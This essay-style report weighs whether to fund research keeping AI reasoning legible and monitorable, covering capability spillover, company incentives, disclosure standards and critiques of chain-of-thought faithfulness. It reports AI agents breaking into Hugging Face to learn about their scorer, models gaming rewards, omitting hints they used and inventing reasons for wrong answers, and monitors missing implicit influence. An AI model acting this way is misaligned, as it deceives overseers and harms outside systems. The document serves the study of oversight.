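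Other people would have made this capability gain without MIRI, so the project deserves almost no blame for it. Those people also produced models that write out their thoughts, which was most of what MIRI had wanted for safety. So p turned out to be high as well, and the project had little effect on either capability or safety. The case is weak evidence about legibility projects that succeed, because MIRI never completed the dataset at the planned scale.

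### An architecture that is meant to save computing

Pavlova, Koroliuk and colleagues (2026), in *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning*, propose changing the model's architecture. They note that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. Once a model has written "walkie", it needs little computation to continue with "-talk". Training can lead the model to use its remaining layers to work on later text, and it might use this spare capacity to plan something it never writes down.

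Their design removes the spare capacity by letting the model stop early. They add a small component at every fifth layer that outputs a probability of stopping there. If the model stops, the remaining layers pass its internal state along unchanged, and the model chooses the next token from that state.

Training has two stages. First, the modified model learns from the original, which always uses every layer. It learns to stop at layers where the original's prediction was already close to its final one. Reinforcement learning then encourages it to stop sooner, using this reward:

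R = R_task − λ·(average exit layer) − β·D_KL

R_task is the reward for doing the task correctly. The second term penalizes the model for using deeper layers, and λ sets the size of that penalty. D_KL measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the penalty for that. With a higher λ, the model should have to put more of its reasoning into text.

In five reinforcement learning runs with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on questions about what characters in a story know or believe rose from 47% to between 55% and 60%. The average share of layers used fell from 98% to about 95%. The model mostly learned to skip the last layer, and it skipped more layers on a few easy tokens. Its answers were slightly less coherent than the unmodified model's.

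Pavlova and colleagues describe these results as preliminary, and they are too weak to establish a capability gain. Each accuracy score comes from 60 questions, so a single run's score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. The reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers, which could explain the improvement on its own. The saving in computing is small too. If the method works as intended, the model will write longer chains of thought, and a chain just over 3% longer would cancel the saving. Stronger pressure to stop early made the text much less coherent in the team's tests on a smaller model. The most aggressive setting saved 22.4% of the layers, but its text scored 1.1 out of 10 for coherence. A milder setting saved 6.4%, and its text scored 7.5.

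The safety gain is even less certain, because the team has not yet tested whether the method makes reasoning more faithful or easier to monitor. A model could use fewer layers per token and still produce text that omits the real reasons for its answer.

The team nevertheless expects a negative alignment tax, since companies could adopt the method to cut costs and also get better oversight. That would help adoption, but it is also a capability spillover, because cheaper computation lets a company run more agents or have each one reason for longer. Companies can also set λ to favor performance over oversight, so if the method became popular for its savings, its effect on safety would depend on the value they chose.

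### Whether some spillover is welcome

Capability gains that make readable systems more competitive might draw developers away from more dangerous designs, a possible benefit left out so far, when capability has counted only as a harm. Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, made a similar argument in 2023 about early agents such as AutoGPT, which split a goal into steps and used a language model to carry out each one.

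People could understand the agent's steps, and the language model chose them largely by imitating what people would do, so the agent would tend to avoid plans that people found unacceptable. If these agents worked better, developers could also reach a given level of capability with weaker individual models, which Christiano thought less likely to be deceptive. At the same level of capability, the world would be safer if it relied more on these agents and less on larger models.

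Christiano had a second reason to worry less about speeding up agents. In 2023 companies were spending far more on larger models than on better agents. If they didn't find the easy improvements to agents then, someone might make them all at once later, when the models were more dangerous. Christiano guessed that accelerating AI by a day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, because developers would have used up some of the easy improvements. A day with very powerful AI systems would probably be worth at least twice as much for safety work as a day in 2023. On those guesses the loss and the gain roughly cancel out, even before counting any advantage of readable steps.

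Christiano still strongly discouraged safety researchers from building better agents, calling it a very poorly leveraged way to improve safety. The effect on safety was probably positive but uncertain, and companies were already looking for the same improvements, so one more researcher would add little. In the rule's terms, k might be close to zero or even negative for this kind of capability, but r was so high that k hardly mattered. Christiano's main conclusion was that researchers should share more information about what models can do, because the benefits might be five to ten times as large as the harm from acceleration.

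In the comments on the argument, Oliver Habryka objected that developers would not keep building agents this way. Habryka thought the fastest route to capable agents was end-to-end reinforcement learning, in which developers reward success at a complicated task and let the model work out how to do it. Such agents would be hard to audit. Habryka also predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful as models improved, and that models would do the same work internally.

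Habryka was right about the training method. Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, whereas Christiano had guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided human examples at first because human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The agents that broke into Hugging Face to learn about their scorer are strong evidence against Christiano's view that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

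Christiano was right about what the reasoning would look like, at least for the next few years. When Habryka pressed him, he predicted that models trained end to end would still use steps that people could superficially understand, and that the gap between immediate answers and reasoned ones would grow. R1 solved 61.8% of a set of competition problems from 2024, using an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning. GPT-4o, which answered without long reasoning, solved 24.7%. Habryka had expected pressure for short answers to move planning inside the model, but R1-Zero's responses grew longer throughout training. They also mixed English and Chinese, which DeepSeek later corrected with a slight loss in performance.

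More recent evidence again favours Habryka. Notably, GPT-6 Astra is better able to work without a chain of thought. Christiano had partly anticipated this, because he expected chains of thought to become less faithful on questions of any fixed difficulty, though he thought models would keep using them for harder ones.

Christiano's argument is weaker for today's agents than for those of 2023, because much of the expected safety came from steps that people designed or that models copied from people. Reinforcement learning now shapes those steps instead. The argument still supports capability gains that only models with readable reasoning can use. These could include a method that makes written reasoning more competitive with latent reasoning, but not a fix to a flawed reward, which would improve a model with hidden reasoning just as much.

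### Asking experts before funding the work

A funder has to judge whether research will also make AI more capable before the research exists. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research since renamed Coefficient Giving, tried asking experts. Ajeya Cotra was preparing the grant programmes it announced in *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023), which would fund better measurements of what language models could do in the real world. Cotra expected this work to bring superhuman AI sooner, either by revealing commercial uses that attracted investment or by helping researchers improve architectures and training more quickly, but still thought the benefits were greater.

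The danger in acting on such a belief is the unilateralist's curse. If many people could each launch a project, the most optimistic may go ahead even when most of the others correctly think it harmful. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (Cotra, 2023) describes the survey as a check on this. Cotra wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on catastrophic risks from AI for several years, and tried to include the main schools of thought. Cotra sent them short descriptions of the programmes and their risks, and asked whether the work would be positive or negative, leaving aside other uses of the money.

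Of the 30 people who replied, 11 answered "positive", 14 answered "lean positive", 4 had no idea, and 1 leaned negative. Even if all 17 people who did not reply had been opposed, 25 of the 47 would have been in favour. But the respondents were less comfortable than the totals suggest, since 11 of the 30 described their first instinct as torn.

The written answers are more useful for judging a particular grant. Habryka leaned positive, but said it depended on how much research into more capable agents the programme funded. Habryka would have opposed a $5 million run training advanced models in many game environments, but thought fine-tuning runs under about $1 million were probably good. Soares had no idea whether the programme would help, and feared that evaluations would give people a false sense of security without any workable plan for responding to dangerous results. Soares's doubt was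 about S, the safety gain, while Habryka's was mainly about C.

Measurement is also hard to separate from development. Max Nadeau, presenting the programmes in a webinar, said that people who build a benchmark often have to put some effort into building a capable agent to test it with. The programmes excluded projects whose purpose was to build better agents, and Nadeau expected most of the effort to go into measurement.

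A survey like this can stop a funder from acting on an unusual opinion, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the field shares. The respondents all worked on reducing risks from AI, and many probably knew each other's arguments. For a legibility project, a funder could include engineers who train models and ask narrower questions, such as whether a company would use the method to improve a product and whether another group would publish something equivalent within a year. The answers would give rough values for C, p and r, and the funder could check them a year later, which it couldn't do with a vote on whether the work is good overall.

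## The case that companies will fund it anyway

Readable reasoning helps companies build and run the reasoning models they sell, and answer for the models' mistakes. If companies would pay to preserve it anyway, a charity that funds legibility research mostly saves them money. In terms of the rule used earlier, the argument is that p is high, because others would have produced most of the safety gain without outside help.

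### What companies gain from readable reasoning

If someone asks a model to work out the tax on a house sale, and its reasoning shows that it assumed the wrong year of purchase, the person can correct the year and keep the rest of the answer. When Anthropic began showing Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning in February 2025, it gave trust as one reason, because people can check a model's answers more easily when they can watch it think. Developers debug in the same way. If an agent fails after two hours because it misread a file name in the first five minutes, its reasoning may show the mistake even if the error message doesn't.

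Regulated customers may also need records to explain their decisions, such as why a bank refused a loan or a hospital changed a dose. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that the services of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon's cloud business all let customers trace requests to an account. But these logs show who asked for what and when, not why the model answered as it did. Some customers also want the AI company to keep fewer records. OpenAI stores logs for 30 days by default to look for abuse, but approved customers can choose to have it retain nothing. So demand for records does not always lead to demand for stored reasoning.

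Companies' strongest commercial reason to fund legibility research is the need to monitor their own agents. An agent with access to a company's code and computers can leak secrets or ruin weeks of research. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for internal use that starts with probes of the model's activations, followed by a model that reviews the agent's work, a second agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally human staff. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress in general (Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*). If so, a company that can't monitor its agents will have to hold back its own research.

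### How DeepSeek paid for readable text

DeepSeek-R1 shows a company accepting a cost for legibility. Its predecessor, R1-Zero, switched between English and Chinese in the middle of its reasoning, because its training rewarded correct answers in a fixed format and nothing else about the text. For R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of readable examples. During reinforcement learning it then added a reward for language consistency:

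language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency to the reward for a correct answer. The added reward is the share of words in the chain of thought that are in the language of the question, so if 850 of 1,000 words are English in response to an English question, it is 0.85. When DeepSeek tested the method on a smaller model, language mixing grew worse during training without the added reward but stayed under control with it. The added reward left math scores about the same and made coding scores slightly worse. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people preferred the more readable text.

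DeepSeek said it used the readable examples mainly for product reasons, so the work didn't need a safety budget. Users found reasoning more engaging when it sounded like a person thinking aloud, so R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero did. DeepSeek also warned that this style might lead users to trust the model more than they should.

The warning was apt, because the language reward measures only which language the words are in, so a misleading explanation in fluent English earns as much as an honest one. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of whether models disclose what influenced their answers. Researchers added hints about the answer to questions and, where a model used the hint, checked whether its reasoning mentioned it. R1's did 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 25%. Both models are old now, and the questions were easy enough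 that the models may not have needed to write out their reasoning. Even so, DeepSeek's customers got readable text but not a reliable account of why the model answered as it did.

The language reward is also a form of training on the chain of thought, which OpenAI tries to avoid. This reward seems fairly harmless because a model can satisfy it without hiding anything. Rewarding reasoning for sounding confident or polite would be riskier, though users might well like the result.

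### What companies already spend on measurement

System cards show what work companies have paid for, though they don't include budgets. In April 2026 OpenAI released most of the data it uses to test monitorability and the code for calculating the scores (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). It also added results from the full set of tests to the system cards of four older models.

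Some of this work is unglamorous statistics that a charity might otherwise expect to fund. In the tests that change something in the input, OpenAI runs a model on each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it. Guan and colleagues used to keep every problem where the change seemed to make the behaviour in question more common. But even when a change has no real effect, the behaviour will look more common about half the time by chance, and there is no effect for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to decide whether an effect is real and the other 40% to score the monitor. The old method had shown monitorability falling late in one training run. Under the new method, too few problems had a real effect after about step 600 for them to report a score.

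Other companies also publish results. Davies and Bearman compared the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on five indicators. All three fully reported uplift, which is how much better a monitor does when it can read the chain of thought as well as the actions. OpenAI was the first to include this in a system card, for GPT-5.4 Thinking. On each of the other four indicators, all three reported only part of what Davies and Bearman wanted. The companies also use different definitions and tests, so a customer can't use the results to tell whose model is easiest to monitor.

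Faithfulness gets less attention than monitoring. None of the three publishes a set of tests covering all the main ways that reasoning can be unfaithful. Guan and colleagues explain why OpenAI cares about faithfulness only where it affects monitorability. A model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, which makes its account incomplete, but any monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow the work. This priority is sensible for a company that wants to catch misbehaving agents, but it makes companies less likely to pay for research on faithfulness for its own sake.

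OpenAI has promised to keep reporting monitorability in the system cards of its frontier reasoning models, but only as long as monitorability remains an important part of its safety strategy. If OpenAI came to rely on something else, the promise would lapse at the time when outsiders would most want to know what had happened to the chain of thought.

A company can also pay for a good monitor and fail to use it where it matters, as OpenAI did before the attack on Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) notes that monitoring had not been tried in that case, so it had not been shown to fail. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid the incident, so a commercial incentive to fund monitoring does not guarantee that a company will do enough of it.

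Companies do spend more on safety after a public failure. OpenAI extended its monitoring, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety (Ajeya Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, September 2026). Slower training is expensive in a competitive market. But a company will respond this way only to failures it notices, and legibility research is most valuable for finding the ones it would otherwise miss.

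### What customers are allowed to read

AI companies differ in how much of their models' reasoning they show. Ansari reports that Anthropic has settings that return the raw reasoning, a summary, or only a signature. But when Anthropic released Claude 4 in 2025, customers received summaries and had to make special arrangements to see the full text. OpenAI provides only summaries. Google shows the full reasoning in its developer console but returns only a signature to programs that connect to the model.

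A signature is a coded value that lets a company confirm that its own model produced a piece of reasoning and that nobody has altered it. This is useful when a customer's software sends earlier reasoning back to the model for the next step. However, a signature doesn't help the customer understand the reasoning, and a misleading chain of thought can have a valid one.

Pachocki says that OpenAI has hidden the chain of thought since its first reasoning model mainly to protect it from pressure to make public reasoning look harmless, and secondarily to prevent distillation by rivals. OpenAI's September 2024 announcement was less clear about the order of its reasons, listing user experience and competitive advantage alongside the chance to monitor the reasoning. The two accounts are compatible, but hiding the text also suited OpenAI commercially, so the decision doesn't show how much it would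 give up for monitoring alone.

Raw reasoning sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer, which gives companies another reason to hide it. Davies and Bearman therefore ask for access only for qualified outsiders, such as governments, accredited researchers and evaluators working inside a company. Developers have already given METR access to internal models and their raw reasoning for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said it may share raw traces for specific safety purposes. Anthropic would generally try to share details of a model's architecture that matter a great deal to a risk assessment with evaluators, but it worries about leaks.

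If hiding the reasoning protects it, customer demand may do little for safety and could even do harm. Customers want a short, clear and reassuring explanation. A company can provide one by having another model rewrite the raw text, which costs far less than keeping the raw text readable. OpenAI has already done something like this in a report on misbehaving agents, but it printed the "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning, so readers could compare the two. A customer who sees only the rewritten version would not notice if the original drifted into private shorthand.

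### Costs that push the other way

Customers who can't read the reasoning can still see what it costs. Ansari notes that Anthropic and OpenAI count reasoning tokens separately from the answer, and that Google lets customers choose how much reasoning a model does. Suppose reasoning tokens cost $10 per million, and one model needs 8,000 of them per question while another reaches the same accuracy with 2,000. The reasoning would cost 8 cents per question with the first model and 2 cents with the other, so a customer asking a million questions a day would save about $22 million a year by switching. If both models generate 100 tokens per second, each answer would also arrive a minute sooner.

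Shorter reasoning can still be readable, and cutting repetition might even help a monitor. The danger is that a company will find it more efficient to move the reasoning out of the text altogether. Davies and Bearman think that removing the need to reason in natural language could make models much more efficient and capable, which gives competing companies a reason to do it. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses*, covers reports that GPT-6 Astra has a more efficient design that worries safety experts, as well as Pachocki's assurance that OpenAI is committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable.

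Some of the pressure comes from standard ways of improving models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with better pre-training can do more without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make them better at controlling what they write. DeepSeek gave up a little coding performance for consistent language, but a company might have to give up much more to keep its most capable models monitorable.

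### Why each company may do too little

A company that keeps its model monitorable pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to others. Hugging Face would have gained from better monitoring at OpenAI. Customers of any other company that a rogue agent might attack would also gain, as would competitors who could copy the monitoring methods. Economists expect companies to supply too little of anything that benefits others in this way. Published tests and methods are close to a public good in the strict sense, because anyone can use them without leaving less for others.

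Some of the disadvantage of staying monitorable exists only because competitors don't do the same. In an invented example of why this matters, staying monitorable is worth 3 arbitrary units to the company itself and 6 to everyone else.

| | Company acts alone | Competitors follow the same rule |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the company | 3 | 3 |
| Direct cost | 2 | 2 |
| Sales lost to less careful competitors | 3 | 0 |
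| Net result for the company | −2 | 1 |

If the company preserves monitorability alone, it loses 2, so it will probably give it up, even though everyone else would have gained 6. If its competitors follow the same rule, it gains 1, so a shared standard could work without much enforcement as long as each company can see the others complying. If the direct cost were 4 instead of 2, the company would lose 1 even with the rule, and someone would have to force or pay it to comply.

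Davies and Bearman describe the same problem. Most frontier developers seem to value monitorability, but each may hesitate to pay for it without some assurance that the others will too. Davies and Bearman considered only American companies. If a standard left out strong competitors elsewhere, the companies following it would again lose some sales to those competitors and have a reason to abandon it.

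OpenAI paid for its tests and let rivals use them, saying it hoped other developers would start reporting the same results. A company worried about losing sales to less careful competitors has a good reason to make their conduct easier to see, so the release may not be evidence against the public-good argument.

The release of GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that reputational pressure is too weak. OpenAI disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors, which drew a lot of criticism, including questions from US Senator Chris Van Hollen. OpenAI released the model anyway. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough, though without it OpenAI might have disclosed less or let monitorability fall further.

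The share of this work that companies would produce anyway therefore varies a lot by project. They would probably produce nearly all of the debugging tools and clearer explanations for customers, and most of the monitors that protect a company from its own agents. They would produce a smaller share of the tests that allow fair comparisons between companies, the outside checks on their claims, and the training methods that keep reasoning faithful but somewhat reduce performance. These last three also have less capability spillover than debugging tools, so the work that companies neglect often does more for safety relative to capability.

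### The calls for a shared standard in September 2026

The argument over Astra led people inside the companies to ask for common limits. TNW reported on September 5 that Pachocki had warned against a race toward models whose reasoning can't be monitored. In an essay the next day, he wrote that companies' voluntary safety policies should develop into "widely mandated safety bars" that they must meet to continue development, and that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until such standards existed. Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said he would love to see the leading laboratories commit to never training a frontier model that reasons in an unmonitorable way.

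These people were asking for rules that would bind their own employer. One reason may be that, as the table above suggests, a company that already wants to stay monitorable gains if its competitors have to do the same. Because it can't be certain that they will, it may also hold back from strict promises of its own. In its system card for Astra, OpenAI promises not to let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that its models are aligned, but it gives no figure for the limit.

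Redwood Research asked each AI company to publish a policy listing the architectures that could harm monitorability, the evidence it would need to rule out such harm, and how it would weigh monitorability against performance. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind support commitments by developers, or possibly regulation, to preserve transparent architectures. A developer that wanted to move away from chains of thought would first have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. The developer has both the model and the money to test this.

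Cotra is more cautious about auditing. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. A model may also do well on an alignment test because its training taught it to game the test. An auditor who certified compliance under these conditions could create false confidence. Cotra's objection is a reason to share the underlying evidence, and to fund better measurement before setting a passing score.

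### Norms, reporting duties and accountability

The industry had already agreed on some norms. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) asks developers to publish monitorability tests, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", and prefer architectures that need written reasoning until interpretability can offer as much insight. It also asks them to use monitorability scores in their decisions, so a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but much less legible. The Forum does not recommend that companies publish their internal chains of thought because, like Pachocki, it worries that publication would create pressure to clean up the reasoning.

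The norms are weakest when following them would hurt a company's business most. Two of the recommendations begin with "all else equal", a condition rarely met when a competitor has a faster model, and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of the recommendations. Employees and critics can still cite the brief, and a company that abandons readable reasoning has to explain why. In the table's terms, the brief might reduce the sales a company expects to lose, but only if the company believes that others will follow the norms too.

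Davies and Bearman want to make compliance easier to see. Davies first circulated the scheme in July 2026 with another co-author, Oliver Guest, and Davies and Bearman had updated it by November. Starting from 21 possible disclosures, Davies and Guest scored each one for how informative, measurable and easy to check it was, how easily developers could collect it, and how likely they were to agree. The five in the updated scheme are:

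- access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture
- a score for how readable the reasoning is
- results from several kinds of faithfulness test
- the share of harmful behaviour that escapes the monitor
- the improvement in monitoring that comes from reading the chain of thought

The scores reflect the judgement of the scheme's designers, who consulted about ten researchers. The designers also let companies choose their own tests, so that methods can improve and developers have no single benchmark to game. As a result, companies may go on publishing figures that nobody can compare. The scheme mostly leaves out questions about how a company trained its model, because that information is commercially sensitive and hard for outsiders to verify. If monitorability falls, outsiders might therefore be unable to tell whether the company caused it by putting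 pressure on the chain of thought.

Europe has gone further than voluntary disclosure. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice must file their monitorability evaluations with the AI Office, as TNW points out. The office can ask follow-up questions, which readers of a system card can't do. The duty should also lead companies to spend more on measurement, raising p for that kind of work. But a company can report a bad result and still release the model, so the duty puts less pressure on companies to keep reasoning readable. Ansari identifies another gap. The main compute thresholds, including the EU's, depend on how much computing a developer used to train a model, and they create no duties for inference, when the model reasons for customers.

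Courts may eventually give companies more reason to fund legibility research than filings do. In *Suspicious Minds*, published in Lawfare, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability and that companies should not gain capability at the expense of scrutiny. They point to the series of incidents in 2026 in which agents from several companies attacked outside systems. After such an incident, people who suffered losses may want to know what the agent was trying to do and whether the company could have stopped it. If the agent's reasoning was never readable, they may have no way to find out.

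Liability could also make companies less willing to keep readable records. A chain of thought in which an agent calls its own conduct unauthorised is useful to an investigator and damaging to the company in court. A company that expects to be sued might prefer a model that leaves no such evidence. The law would discourage this only if a missing record hurt the company at least as much as a damaging one. When documents have been destroyed, American judges can already sometimes let a jury assume the contents were unfavourable. A similar rule for AI would give companies a financial reason to keep their agents' reasoning readable, even if customers never asked to see it.

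## The case that safety effort should go to methods that do not depend on readable reasoning

Legibility research might be a poor use of safety money if readable reasoning is the wrong thing to rely on, even if the research favours safety over capability and companies neglect it. Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, made a similar argument in 2026 after a workshop on monitoring chains of thought. Potts accepts that the work is sincere and that chain-of-thought monitoring is useful today, but thinks researchers should depend on it less and put more effort into monitoring models' internal states.

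### Potts's argument

Potts expects companies to choose performance over readability if the two conflict, because they adopted chains of thought for performance.

Some people at the workshop wanted to ban recurrent architectures, which can reason at length without producing text, and some hoped to make models do all their thinking in writing. Potts thinks the second goal is unattainable. A model does a lot of computation when it reads a question, and more each time it writes a token. It may settle on an answer before it writes anything. Even if that answer is right, the model may have reached it by a faulty method that will fail on similar questions, and a chain of thought written afterwards may not reveal the fault.

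The participants knew that models sometimes leave the real causes of their answers out of their reasoning. Most were not very worried, because current models are bad at deceiving people through their reasoning. Potts found this surprising in people who expected AI to keep improving quickly. The participants also hoped to train models to reason honestly, but Potts thinks this is relevant only when a model's builders and monitors share a goal. For example, a bank that monitors an agent from a supplier it distrusts can't assume that the supplier trained the agent to be honest. Training is also imperfect, so Potts would plan for the possibility of deceptive reasoning even when everyone is cooperating.

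Potts claims that a model's internal states contain a fuller record than its text, but doubts that existing tools are good enough to read them well. Potts also admits that people might expect an interpretability researcher to favour interpretability.

OpenAI had not yet released the reasoning of the agents that broke into Hugging Face when Potts wrote. Potts bet that the reasoning would contain a detailed record of their actions, and said that researchers should radically rethink chain-of-thought monitoring if it didn't. The outside investigators later found the reasoning very informative, especially about the agents' motives, so monitoring did well on a test that one of its critics had chosen.

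The earlier rule can't settle the dispute, because it compares a project with doing nothing, whereas Potts compares it with other safety work. But Potts's argument does imply a lower S, the safety gain, because a better monitor adds less safety if it misses the most dangerous behaviour or soon stops working.

### What models leave out

The best-known evidence for this view is a 2025 experiment by Anthropic in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 usually failed to mention the hints they had used. The hints included innocent ones, such as a professor's opinion, and ones that should have worried an overseer, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system and could see the answer. Claude mentioned the worrying hints 41% of the time and R1 only 19%. Unfaithful chains of thought were on average much longer than faithful ones, so the models weren't leaving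 hints out to save space.

Anthropic then trained an early version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its reasoning and so describe it more faithfully. Faithfulness at first rose 63% from its starting level on one evaluation and 41% on another. It then levelled off, and did not exceed 28% on the first or 20% on the second even with much more training.

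Another experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. They often invented reasons for the wrong answer. For instance, a model asked which of four things raises the risk of cancer might follow a hint to "fish" and write a long defence of that answer without mentioning the hint.

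*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that an explanation is faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include everything important that led to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that step was not a reason for it. The paper describes a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. The model's final answer is right, but the written steps don't explain how it got there.

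### False assurance

Readers may trust such explanations more than they should. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated that 244 treat them as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher in medicine (16 of 42 papers) and autonomous systems (17 of 27). Barez and colleagues describe a hypothetical self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies it as a road sign, while its chain of thought reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believed the chain of thought would look for the fault in the wrong part of the system.

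*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that misleading reasoning also occurs, though rarely, on naturally worded questions without planted hints. It concludes that chains of thought are better for flagging unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. Likewise, a trace that mentions cheating gives an overseer a reason to act, but a trace with nothing suspicious is weaker evidence of honesty, because the agent may have cheated without writing about it. A company that gives an agent more access because its traces look clean is relying on that weaker evidence.

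A monitor's test results can give false assurance too. Researchers often test monitors by telling a model to do something secretly and checking whether the monitor notices. Duzan (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, compared such instructions with casual remarks that nudged the model but didn't ask it to hide anything. The remarks still changed the model's behaviour, but in two of the four settings monitors detected the influence 41 to 46 percentage points less often. When Duzan added system-prompt instructions like those a developer might use to reduce bias, detection fell to as low as 5%, while the influence remained. A developer who had tested the monitor only with explicit instructions would have greatly overestimated its ability to detect this kind of influence.

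### Tasks on which reading often fails

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, introduced nine tasks for comparing ways to analyse reasoning. Both human reviewers and monitors based on frontier language models often did no better than chance.

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, includes a task in which a method is given part of a chain of thought by Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and must predict whether the model will stop thinking within the next 100 tokens. To find the right answer, the researchers let the model continue from the same point 50 times, and they kept only cases where at least 45 continuations agreed. When the monitor, GPT-5.2, had to answer yes or no, it nearly always predicted that Qwen3-32B was about to stop. Probes of Qwen3-32B's activations did far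 better, even when they had been trained on different kinds of problem from those in the test.

In another task, the model is told that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, which is always correct. The task is to determine whether the model worked out the answer or deferred to the professor. Scores use a slightly adjusted version of Guan and colleagues' measure, on which random guessing gets about 0.25. Given no examples, GPT-5.2 scored 0.77 on one set of questions and 0.46 on a set of a different kind, where the best probe scored 0.67.

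These results support Potts less than they seem to. To encourage better methods, the researchers looked for tasks on which GPT-5.2 did badly. An earlier version of the project, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, reports that having a language model read the text is often enough for simple detection tasks. Predicting when a model will stop thinking is also very different from catching sabotage.

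The internal methods were not dependable either. In a task about whether a model was just agreeing with the user, linear probes scored 0.81 on moral dilemmas but fell to about chance on judging sarcasm. TF-IDF, which looks only at how often words appear in the text, was one of the better methods overall. Where it beat GPT-5.2, the text contained useful information that GPT-5.2 had missed, so a better reader of the text might have been enough.

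A result that *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) attributes to Mirtaheri and Belkin is more favourable to Potts. Their probes, applied before a model had written anything, matched a monitor that read the whole chain of thought at predicting whether the model would use a hint. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the monitor.

### When the monitor is the weak point

A monitor can fail because the text leaves something out or because the monitor misunderstands it, and the remedies differ. Li and colleagues had a jury of language models judge security analyses. On one model's analyses, the jury agreed exactly with the human labels 42% of the time, while labelling every analysis "correct" would have scored 53%. A second human expert, given the same material as the jury, agreed with the first considerably more often than the jury did. Li and colleagues warn that someone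 who blamed this failure on unfaithful reasoning might spend money on making traces longer or more explicit when the monitor needed improvement.

Looking inside the model did not give the team a working monitor either. Probes of its activations could detect whether it had carried out certain steps of a security analysis, such as tracing where data flowed, but classifiers given only the text did about as well. The team also changed activations along a direction linked to finding a vulnerability. This altered the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, so the direction probably had some effect on the answer.

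In a companion study by Li and colleagues, a monitor correctly identified the answers that a hint had changed, but seven attempts to find a compact part of the model responsible for the change failed. The hint's influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may have been too weak to find it. Either way, the study is a reason to doubt that internal methods are ready to replace reading the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues also caution that the monitor's success doesn't show that the reasoning was faithful.

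### Two replies about what the tests measure

The blogger nostalgebraist had already challenged the earlier experiments in 2024, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. To check whether a chain of thought reflects how a model reached its answer, researchers would need to know how the model reached it, and nobody does. The experiments instead tested whether the answer depended on anything besides the text, which is easier to check.

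Some faithfulness experiments altered a model's reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. Nostalgebraist compares this to asking someone what language people speak in Paris, then taking control of their voice. The person hears their own voice say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then regains control just in time to name the language. "French" is the honest answer, but the experiment would count it as unfaithful.

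Interpretability has similar problems. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into features, but these can be hard to understand and only approximate the original computation. When researchers alter one part of a model, another part may compensate. Researchers don't abandon interpretability over these problems, so nostalgebraist sees no reason to dismiss chains of thought, which are already in ordinary language and help produce the answer. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes internal evidence is more trustworthy, but it doesn't address Potts's worry about future models, and nostalgebraist agreed that strong enough training pressure would lead models to hide their reasoning.

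Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, add that an explanation can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. They sampled many chains of thought from three small models and calculated how often at least one in a group of 16 mentioned the hint. When the hint came from a professor, the figure was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. Sampling more chains made little difference when the hint was in metadata or marked by black squares.

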